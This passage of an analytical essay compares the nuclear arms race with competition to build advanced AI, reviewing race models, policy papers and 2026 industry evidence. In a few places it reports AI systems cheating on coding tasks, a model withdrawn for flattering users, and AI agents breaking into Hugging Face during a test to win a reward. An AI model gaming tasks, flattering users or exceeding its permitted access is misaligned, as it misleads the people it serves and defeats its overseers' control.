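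Nobody can say with confidence when nuclear weapons took their largest share of the American economy, because Schwartz found that the government never tried to track their full cost. He estimated that it spent nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, or about $98 billion a year. American GDP was about $8 trillion in 1996 and smaller in every earlier year, so the average share was above 1.2%. That is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share, partly because Schwartz included bombers and missiles and the Manhattan Project figure does not.

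Warheads were a small part of nuclear weapons spending. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* (1998) puts the average cost of designing, testing and building them during the Cold War at $3.64 billion a year, excluding the nuclear material.

The testing pause of 1959 and 1960 probably contributed to the record number of tests in 1962, because it had left both countries with untested designs. That year was also unusually risky. The Soviet Union exploded 79 devices, all but one in the atmosphere, and the Cuban missile crisis came in October.

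For the United States, the race was most intense from about 1950 to 1962. Spending peaked near the beginning of that period, and deployment and testing were fastest near the end. The American effort was weakest in 1946 and 1947, just after the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had no such lull. It began its crash programme in August 1945 and added missiles fastest in 1967.

### Why the race went on

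Robert McNamara gave the best-known explanation in a speech in September 1967. He argued that when either country built up its nuclear forces, or even looked able to, the other necessarily reacted. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". It is the security dilemma applied to arsenals, and fear of a first strike makes it worse. This helps explain why the race peaked late. In 1945 the Soviet Union had nothing that could threaten American bombs, so the United States had little to react to.

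McNamara had sounded different in private. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), quotes him telling President Kennedy in December 1962 to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". The government had known for more than a year that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. McNamara was allowing for uncertainty about the future, but Soviet planners could hardly tell the resulting buildup apart from a bid for superiority.

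In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after both could retaliate because neither trusted the stalemate to last. A more accurate missile or a better way of tracking submarines might let one country destroy the other's weapons, so each had reason to look for such an advantage and to guard against it. Many theorists had expected competition to fade at that point, since neither country could then win a nuclear war.

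Brendan Green makes a related argument about the 1970s in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). In his account, American officials used arms control to limit competition in numbers, which suited the Soviet Union, and shift it towards quality, where the United States expected to do better. The 1972 agreements fit this account well, because they froze launchers but did not restrict accuracy or multiple warheads. The argument explains less about the late 1950s, when most of the warheads the United States added were for battlefield weapons, such as artillery shells, that could not disarm the Soviet Union.

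Norris also thinks Americans tried to gain security through better technology, but he considers that approach a mistake. The Soviet Union eventually matched every advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and each Soviet success gave the Americans a new problem.

Norris's other two explanations are domestic: rivalry between the armed services, and an idea of deterrence so elastic that it could justify any weapon. In 1956 and 1957 Lieutenant General James Gavin told a congressional committee that the army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. He estimated that a typical field army might use 423 warheads in one day of intense combat. General Thomas Power, who headed the Strategic Air Command, suggested to Kennedy that the country have 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Norris regards all such numbers as arbitrary, including the smaller ones the government settled on.

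Rivalry between the US military services explains the size of the arsenal better than it explains the timing of the buildup, because Truman gave the services little money to compete for until after the first Soviet atomic test and the start of the Korean War.

The Soviet Union had domestic pressures too. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites a 1995 study for the Pentagon which found that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology. But the study attributed the quantity of Soviet weapons mainly to a huge defence industry that needed stable, continuous production.

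The most thorough attempt to sort out these explanations was a secret study, the *History of the Strategic Arms Competition*. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, commissioned it in 1974 from Ernest May, a Harvard historian, and two other scholars. They had access to highly classified American records but had to rely partly on intelligence reports for Soviet decisions. The study was finished in 1981 and runs to more than a thousand pages. The three scholars tried to establish when each government was imitating the other, defending itself or acting on its own initiative. In a passage that Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, the three concluded that neither country had built its forces only in direct reaction to the other. They also rejected any general rule about Soviet designs or the momentum of technology.

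According to William Burr's commentary, which accompanies a tribute to May by Wampler (2009), the history also found that Americans had greatly exaggerated Soviet power after the war. Much of what they said about the threat reflected fear of what the Soviets might do more than evidence of what they were doing. The history also found that the American buildup of 1950 to 1953 was partly meant to impress American power on everyone else, so it was not "wholly defensive". Burr adds that the three scholars gave little weight to Stalin's worries about security.

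Trachtenberg and colleagues go further than May's group, finding no evidence that American restraint had ever produced restraint in return. Their institute favours modernising American nuclear forces, and many of their interviewees were former officials responsible for such programmes. The monopoly years support their finding, because the Soviet Union sped up while the United States slowed down. But both countries stopped testing for all of 1959 and 1960. That pause is fairly good evidence that the two governments could sometimes slow down together, though it is weak evidence that unilateral restraint works, because it was mutual and did not last.

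### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, one of the most influential American nuclear strategists, argued in 1974 that American strategic effort had been falling for years while critics described a race that was spiralling upwards. He dismissed the action-reaction idea as a "portentous tautology". *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits him and his colleagues with introducing the distinction between first-strike and second-strike forces.

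Figures declassified since then support him on several points. Between 1960 and 1974, the explosive power of the American stockpile fell by 59%, and the number of warheads built each year fell from 7,178 to 959. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, whom Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, estimated in 1969 that the United States was spending $8 billion to $9 billion a year on strategic forces and the Soviet Union $16 billion to $18 billion. He wrote that Soviet spending was rising sharply while American spending fell. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built weapons whether the United States was building or cutting its own.

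However, spending and megatons don't reflect the effect of MIRVs, which almost doubled the number of American strategic warheads in the early 1970s. A Soviet planner worried about a first strike would have cared far more about those warheads than about the American budget.

As Arms Control Wonk points out, Wohlstetter acknowledged that the competition was continuing and thought the United States was competing too feebly. His objection is a good one against the idea of a race that escalates without limit. It is consistent with a late peak, because the American effort he saw declining had reached its height in the 1950s and early 1960s, well after the first breakthrough.

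### Two models of technology races

The effect of the closeness of the race is hard to isolate in the historical evidence, because the lead, the stakes and the technology all changed together. Formal models can vary one of these at a time, but they simplify everything else.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states competing to be first with a dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability that it cannot change, and it chooses how much to invest in safety. Every unit of safety costs a unit of performance:

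performance = capability − safety

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. When decisiveness is low, the weaker state can easily win by luck, and when it is extremely high, the better performer always wins. The winner then uses the technology. Its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that this does not cause a disaster, which would harm both states equally.

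Each state values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by its rival at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so enmity measures how much it hates to lose. Its expected payoff is:

chance of winning × own safety + chance of losing × rival's safety × (1 − enmity)

The effect of closeness is easiest to see when each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins. The leader sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes no risk, one ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one barely ahead gives up almost all safety. In each case, the follower chooses a tenth of the leader's safety level.

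Better information can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states can relax if they discover they are far apart, but they cut corners if they discover they are close. In the main numerical example, open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering wide gaps outweighs the harm of discovering narrow ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the idea of decisiveness to the Manhattan Project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. Scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American funding grew enormously. This plausibly explains the project's slow start and fast finish, though the United States had also entered the war by then.

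*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race between two states whose knowledge grows as they compete. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state can see which level the other has reached. In every round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can make, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race but also makes a disaster more likely. At the highest level of knowledge the danger disappears, which gives both states a reason to wait.

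In this model, a close race can be safer than one in which one side leads. A follower with almost no chance of winning waits. A follower that has a decent chance with its crude version, and would hate to lose, uses that version before understanding it. If the same follower caught up, it could get equal performance at less risk. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the follower is capable, but less dangerous when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak.

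The models reach different conclusions because they treat time differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues give each state a fixed capability, so a state that puts more into safety lowers its chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues let a patient state become both safer and more capable. Which assumption is better depends on whether people learn to remove a technology's dangers by working on it. American warhead designers did learn to make accidental explosions less likely, but it took them decades.

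In the second model, making the technology safer can increase the danger. In one example with low enmity, a leader and a follower both use their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that the follower waits, and above about 20% the leader waits too. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to go ahead and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster.

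In neither model can a state decide how much to spend on the race as a whole. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a follower could give up, effort would be highest around the point where it was about to do so. They also found it hard to name any case in which research alone became unbearably expensive, but say that producing and maintaining arms often has been, as with nuclear weapons. That fits the table, where spending peaked with factories and missiles, after most of the basic physics was known.

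### A worked illustration

A simplified version of the first model shows why effort might be greatest when rivals are close. The numbers are invented, and the choice is now about effort instead of safety. Let *p* be one country's chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d + s1 − s2)))

Here *d* is the country's lead, *s1* is its effort, *s2* is its rival's effort and *k* is decisiveness. A small extra effort raises the chance of winning at this rate:

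k × p × (1 − p)

The benefit of trying a little harder is the rate at which effort raises *p*, the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize. If *k* is 1 and the two efforts are equal, *p* is 0.5 and the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a lead of 3, *p* is about 0.953 and the rate is about 0.045, so extra effort is worth more than five times as much at a tie. Doubling *k* makes the difference much larger, since the rate is then 0.5 at a tie and about 0.005 at a lead of 3.

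The follower's chance of winning is 1 − *p*, so extra effort raises it at the same rate as it raises the leader's. According to the formula, a wide gap should make both countries put in less effort, unless the prize is large enough to make up for the poor odds.

### 1945, 1949 and 1957

The formula depends on the lead a government believes it has. Consistent with this, American leaders hurried while they thought Germany might be close, and relaxed after August 1945, when they believed they had years to spare.

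Stalin's behaviour does not fit the formula. He was as far behind as Truman was ahead, so by the formula he should have had just as little reason to try harder, yet he launched a crash programme. He probably did so because coming second was still worth a great deal. In the formula the loser gets nothing, but a Soviet bomb would end the American monopoly whenever it arrived.

It is harder to say how close the race was at the time of the Soviet test of 1949, because the answer depends on which lead is measured. The United States had far more bombs, and by that measure it had little reason to hurry. But the race to build a hydrogen bomb looked very close, since the Atomic Energy Commission thought the Soviets could develop one in about the same time as the United States. Truman acted as though the hydrogen bomb race mattered more.

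The commissioners wrote down their estimate before Truman decided, so this measure of the lead was not chosen afterward to fit the outcome. Oppenheimer's committee had similar information but thought the lead in atomic bombs was protection enough. The case suggests that a new type of weapon can reduce a comfortable lead to something like a tie. The first atomic bomb led to several such weapons, which is perhaps the main reason the race did not peak at the first breakthrough.

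In 1957 the Americans reacted to a missile gap that was mostly imaginary. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as a case of a state taking risks because it wrongly believed it was behind. In their account, Khrushchev hoped his boasts about missiles would discourage the United States from competing, but they did the opposite. His reasoning was consistent with the simple formula, in which a country that thinks it is hopelessly behind gains little by trying. But American planners thought they could catch up within a few years, and they feared losing the whole bomber force if they did not. A modest perceived gap and very high stakes are enough to explain the rush after Sputnik.

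They do not explain what happened once the gap disappeared. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its capabilities. American satellites had in effect revealed them by September 1961, but the United States deployed most of its ICBMs after that.

The United States had a commanding lead in both 1946 and 1961 but relaxed only in 1946. By 1961 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and some means of delivering them, so even a badly outnumbered Soviet force could have destroyed American cities. A lead no longer made the country safe, so American leaders had much less reason to slow down when they were ahead.

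## What the precedent is taken to show about AI racing

People who apply this history to AI disagree about when a race would be worst. Some expect competition to grow once the first AGI exists, while others think the first AGI would end it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries most about the uncertain years before AGI. Several other writers doubt that the race is real or worth winning.

### Racing after the first success

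The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues for a later peak by challenging people who want the United States to race. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, and asks what it would do next. China would then know that AGI was possible and have more and more information about how to build it. It could try to steal or imitate the American system, so it would have strong reason to start a crash programme. The United States could sabotage that programme, threaten air strikes or share its own technology to placate China. Gwern suspects it would choose something easier, such as enjoying a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up.

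This describes Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima well, and the United States had no plan for using its nuclear monopoly except an offer of international control that he was never likely to accept. But Gwern's argument is mainly about the countries that come second. The United States, which was in the lead, relaxed after 1945, so the two countries' efforts did not rise together at first.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more worried about the period before superintelligence is built. They start from what supporters of racing already believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then see the leading project as a threat to its survival and would have to attack before the project was finished.

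In their view, a country could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race. The country might keep its progress secret, but such large data centres would make this hard. Or the rival might think it could still win, but this would mean a very close race with no time for safety. Good security would not solve the problem, because stopping spies from stealing the leader's work would keep the rival from catching up that way and give it more reason to attack.

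In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to be most tempted to race when AI can do AI research by itself. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, the field would advance a decade in a year. A country that gained a lead this way might keep it permanently, so officials might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of the AI. The paper contrasts this with the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

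They also expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. A government might begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could postpone superintelligence, much as the threat of mutual destruction restrained the nuclear arms race.

The nuclear record gives this hope only limited support. The threat of retaliation probably helped prevent a nuclear war, but it did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from adding weapons. The world stockpile peaked in 1986, long after both could survive a first strike and retaliate. There is also little precedent for successful sabotage. The Germans quickly rebuilt the Norwegian heavy-water plant after saboteurs damaged it, and the United States never attacked the Soviet programme.

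Whether these two papers predict a late peak depends on which breakthrough counts as the first. AGI would probably come before superintelligence and might already be transformative, so the dangerous period the papers describe would fall between two breakthroughs. The closest historical case is the hydrogen bomb, which the first atomic bombs made possible and which seemed urgent after the Soviet test.

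Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about the same stage but recommends the opposite response. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, to check that its systems were safe, but that with a two-month lead it would have no margin and would almost certainly rush ahead. He therefore wants the United States to build a large lead, then offer China a deal once China can see that it will lose.

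The years after 1945 are a partial test of this idea. The United States had a four-year lead and did slow down, but mostly through neglect. It did not use the time to make its work much safer, and Los Alamos kept assembling plutonium cores by hand until the practice had killed two people.

Aschenbrenner also says the United States took this path with nuclear weapons, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on the spread of weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb. During its monopoly, the United States had tried to bargain with the Soviet Union and failed. A strong position seems to have helped the two superpowers limit what other countries did, but it did not help the United States stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

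### Would the first AGI settle the matter?

If one country could dominate the rest as soon as it had AGI, there would be no later race to worry about. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why supporters of racing need to believe something like this. A race has a finish line, and the only plausible one for AGI is a decisive strategic advantage. Countries want their economies to grow, but nobody talks about a race to a particular GDP. Losing would also be much less frightening without a decisive advantage, because the losers could catch up and the winner could not dominate all of them together. Rohin Shah doubts that an AGI race would have a finish line for a similar reason.

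Aschenbrenner gives one of the more detailed arguments that the advantage would be decisive. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. His example of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition lost only 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. He thinks even a few months might be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion. He expects the leader to be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines.

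Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead. AI may improve through many small steps, none of them decisive. If so, a country might need to be fifteen steps ahead of its rival rather than one. Meanwhile, the rival could train its own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's models. They report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at two or three on a scale from one to five, where five means resisting the most capable governments. Sabotage could also hold the leader back. An intelligence explosion might still produce a big enough gap, but such fast progress would make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

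Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use example payoffs to show how this changes the decision. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. They then reduce the payoff when both race to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back.

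The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The argument therefore assumes that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. The nuclear record offers little support for this, since Stalin did not slow down when the United States did, and the testing pause of 1959 and 1960 was mutual from the start.

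The atomic monopoly is also the best historical evidence against the idea that being first is enough, because it gave the United States so little control over Stalin. Spies shortened the American lead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect them to do with AI. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the United States had very few bombs and bombers, and that AI-run factories would prevent such shortages. But unwillingness to start a war also held the Americans back, and AI-run factories would not change that. The history shows that a large technical lead can be much less useful than people expect, but not that every lead would be.

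### Is the uncertainty worse than the race?

Two chapters in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, disagree about whether going faster would be dangerous. In one, Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which governments cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do or how those rivals intend to use them. Governments may then assume the worst, which is how the security dilemma usually begins. A faster and more open move to AGI would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, it might also calm crises by helping leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

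Kreps assumes that the main governments and companies could see enough of each other's progress to keep their expectations realistic, for example through published test results and estimates of how much computing power each was using. She acknowledges that a country could hide its progress while others disclosed theirs. Much of the benefit she expects therefore comes from openness, which competition tends to discourage.

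Her historical example is the series of crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other. But these crises all came after the first atomic bomb. The bomb did not end the uncertainty, because governments then had to guess how many weapons their rivals had, how well those weapons worked and who would get the next type first. If AGI followed the same pattern, the most uncertain period could come after it arrived.

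Clarity about a rival's capabilities has also had mixed effects. When satellites disproved the missile gap, the American missile buildup continued, but satellites later made it possible to limit launchers. In the late 1940s, clarity about Soviet progress might have been dangerous, because it would have strengthened the case for attacking first.

In the other chapter, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues that speed itself is the problem. He notes that AI companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. More efficient testing may explain part of the change, but Brundage thinks companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release if it were the whole explanation. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one model that flattered its users, and several widely used coding systems were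 cheating on their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that each might relax its safeguards if others did.

The accidents at the nuclear plants, where managers put output first, support Brundage more than Kreps. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI has since advanced fast enough to make Kreps's long period of uncertainty look unlikely. Her argument could still apply to a shorter period, in which governments would have even less time to understand each other.

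### Races that are imagined or not worth winning

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubted that China was yet trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it had said and done in public as of October 2026. They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States was not consistently acting as if it were in a race either, since it had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They think American talk of a race, much of it from technology companies, could provoke China into starting one.

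The United States has twice hurried because of a race that was at least partly imaginary, first against Germany and then over the missile gap. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, the only scientist to leave for that reason. Daniel Ellsberg later concluded that he and his colleagues at RAND had made the world less safe by working so hard on the missile gap. The Soviet Union may have made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme partly because it suspected the United States of secretly keeping one, although the United States had given its programme up.

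These cases suggest that governments should find out whether a rival is racing before they start a crash programme, and should be especially careful when secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the evidence. Programmes are hard to stop once under way, and neither American programme stopped when the truth came out. An imaginary race can also become a real one, because the American missile buildup gave the Soviet Union a good reason to respond.

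However, governments can just as easily underestimate a rival, as the CIA did with the Soviet bomb programme in the late 1940s. China's public behaviour is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out a hidden effort or a later change of policy. Some Chinese companies are ambitious. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This was a company's plan, not the government's, but most American spending on AI also comes from companies.

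In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that many people are trying to build AI very quickly, but denies that this makes speed a good strategy, even for someone selfish. She imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't learn which by watching other cities pull theirs in, so their hurry is a poor reason to pull in a bigger horse.

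Her distinction between what people are doing and what would benefit them also applies to nuclear weapons. The United States was racing when it put several warheads on each missile, but it had less to gain than it thought, because the Soviet Union could eventually do the same.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a formal model to work out when two self-interested countries would stop developing superintelligence. Each country either pauses, which is safe, or races, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1. A catastrophe costs both countries an amount *C*, which can be greater than 1. For two equally capable countries, each will keep to a pause that the other is also keeping if:

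C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

Here *W* is the share of the prize that the loser misses out on, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything. The other quantity, *σ*, measures uncertainty. When it is small, whoever is ahead almost always wins. A similar formula gives the cost at which a country would pause even while its rival raced. For two equal countries, the formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

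| Situation | To keep a mutual pause | To pause while the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first situation, both countries race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it does not. Katzke and Futerman also think a race to superintelligence would be this kind of trust problem, and that the main task would therefore be to give each country enough confidence in the other. The agreements on nuclear testing and missile launchers worked in roughly this way,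 because each government could check on the other from outside.

Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty encourages racing. That conclusion would fit Gwern's view and Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima, and would count against Kreps's hope that clarity would calm a race. In the formulas, though, *σ* acts more like luck, since it determines only how reliably the more capable country wins. The model therefore supports the conclusion less than it seems to. It also assumes that the race ends when one country succeeds, so it cannot show whether competition would grow afterwards, a limitation Roussel and colleagues acknowledge.

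### How hard AI developers were competing in late 2026

By the end of 2026 there was some direct evidence on resources, pace and risk. This evidence is relevant to some of the assumptions behind the forecasts, but it cannot yet show whether competition peaks before or after the first transformative AI, because there is no consensus on whether such AI has already arrived.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The plans that Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, added up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. That is more than 2% of American GDP, over five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The comparison exaggerates how hard the companies were racing towards AGI, since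 much of this equipment serves ordinary customers and some of it is outside the United States.

The spending fits Gwern's expectation that people put in more effort once they have seen a technology work, but companies that simply see a profitable market would also spend this way. The spending suggests that the competition is at least partly real. It doesn't show that the American and Chinese governments are racing each other to superintelligence.

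The gap between leaders and followers was short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models American companies sold to the public. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, had put the gap for such models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading companies also had stronger models they had not released, so the true gap may have been larger.

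The Soviet Union took about four years to match the first American atomic bomb and three to match the first hydrogen device. A gap of a few months in AI supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. It is also the situation Aschenbrenner fears most, because the leader would have little time to stop and check its work. Both could be right if progress stays gradual for now and speeds up sharply later.

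The evidence on risk is mixed. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release after the model did badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company did this despite having close competitors, which is some evidence for Roussel and colleagues' view that restraint can be in a developer's interest. However, OpenAI gave up fairly little, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

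In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. As with many of the nuclear accidents, it's hard to say how much of the break-in was due to haste and how much to poor understanding of a new technology. The incident gives some support to Brundage's warning that capabilities are advancing faster than companies can learn to control them.

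On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

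They suggested measuring a system's ability by its perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Kaplan also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error instead of by predicting text.

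The exchange is evidence that competitors can sometimes consider slowing down together. Publishing the figures also gave OpenAI the sort of information about a rival that Kreps thinks would make competition less dangerous. But these were two American companies discussing a voluntary scheme, and if only they observed a limit, a Chinese developer a few months behind them could catch up.

Kaplan's objection also has a close precedent in the 1972 missile agreement, which limited launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile. If Kaplan is right, companies that agreed to limit perplexity would similarly make their models more capable through training that the limit did not cover.

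## Where the analogy with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most of these stress the model's limits. Hatz found that researchers more often borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite old proposals to show that radical ideas can get a serious hearing. Researchers have used the Baruch Plan as both a warning and an encouragement.

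The researchers acknowledge that AI is software that changes quickly, that private companies lead the work, and that outsiders have trouble checking what anyone is doing. They also acknowledge that no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers the way Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear age is a single case that cannot be rerun. Most scholars in the review think that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and calls basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed.

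Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it is worth knowing when a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI. This is a fair defence, but the review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations, so it probably left out many people who think the comparison is useless.

The analogy is also easier to defend as a source of policy ideas than as a basis for forecasts. The Baruch Plan can be a useful warning whether or not AI resembles uranium. But anyone who predicts that AI racing will peak after the first breakthrough, because nuclear racing did, has to show that the same causes are at work, since each difference between the technologies could change when the peak comes.

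### AI can speed up AI research

AI systems can write software, run experiments and help design computer chips, so each generation can help build the next. An atomic bomb could ignite a hydrogen bomb, but it could not design one, and people had to find a design that worked. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms, the chips it runs on and the factories that make the chips. They think the early stages may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that AI coding agents do.

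In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

About 88 months passed between the Trinity test and the first hydrogen explosion. If everything had gone ten times faster, the gap would have been less than nine months. But some work doesn't speed up when researchers have better ideas. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

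new time = old time × (fixed share + remaining share ÷ speed-up)

If half of the 88 months had been spent on work that could not be sped up, doing the rest ten times faster would have cut the total only to about 48 months. If that share had been a tenth, the total would have been about 17 months. Both shares are invented, and nobody knows the right one for AI. It may be smaller than it was for the hydrogen bomb, because much AI research takes place on computers, but developers still need chips, electricity and time to train large models.

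This difference brings the expected peak closer to the first breakthrough, perhaps by years. It also makes a lull like the one in 1946 and 1947 less likely, since the Americans relaxed partly because they thought they had plenty of time. Some of the effort might even come before the breakthrough. Stalin could wait for Hiroshima before committing fully because a bomb built four years late was still very useful to him, but a government that expected AI to improve itself within months might think it too risky to wait.

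### Does an AI advantage level off?

Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had a second-strike force, more weapons added little to their ability to deter an attack. Both kept building, but the small benefit of extra weapons made it easier to agree on limits in 1972. For the same reason, a country that got nuclear weapons late could still get most of the benefit. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that being second, third or fourth to get them mattered as much during the Cold War as it would have during the Second World War.

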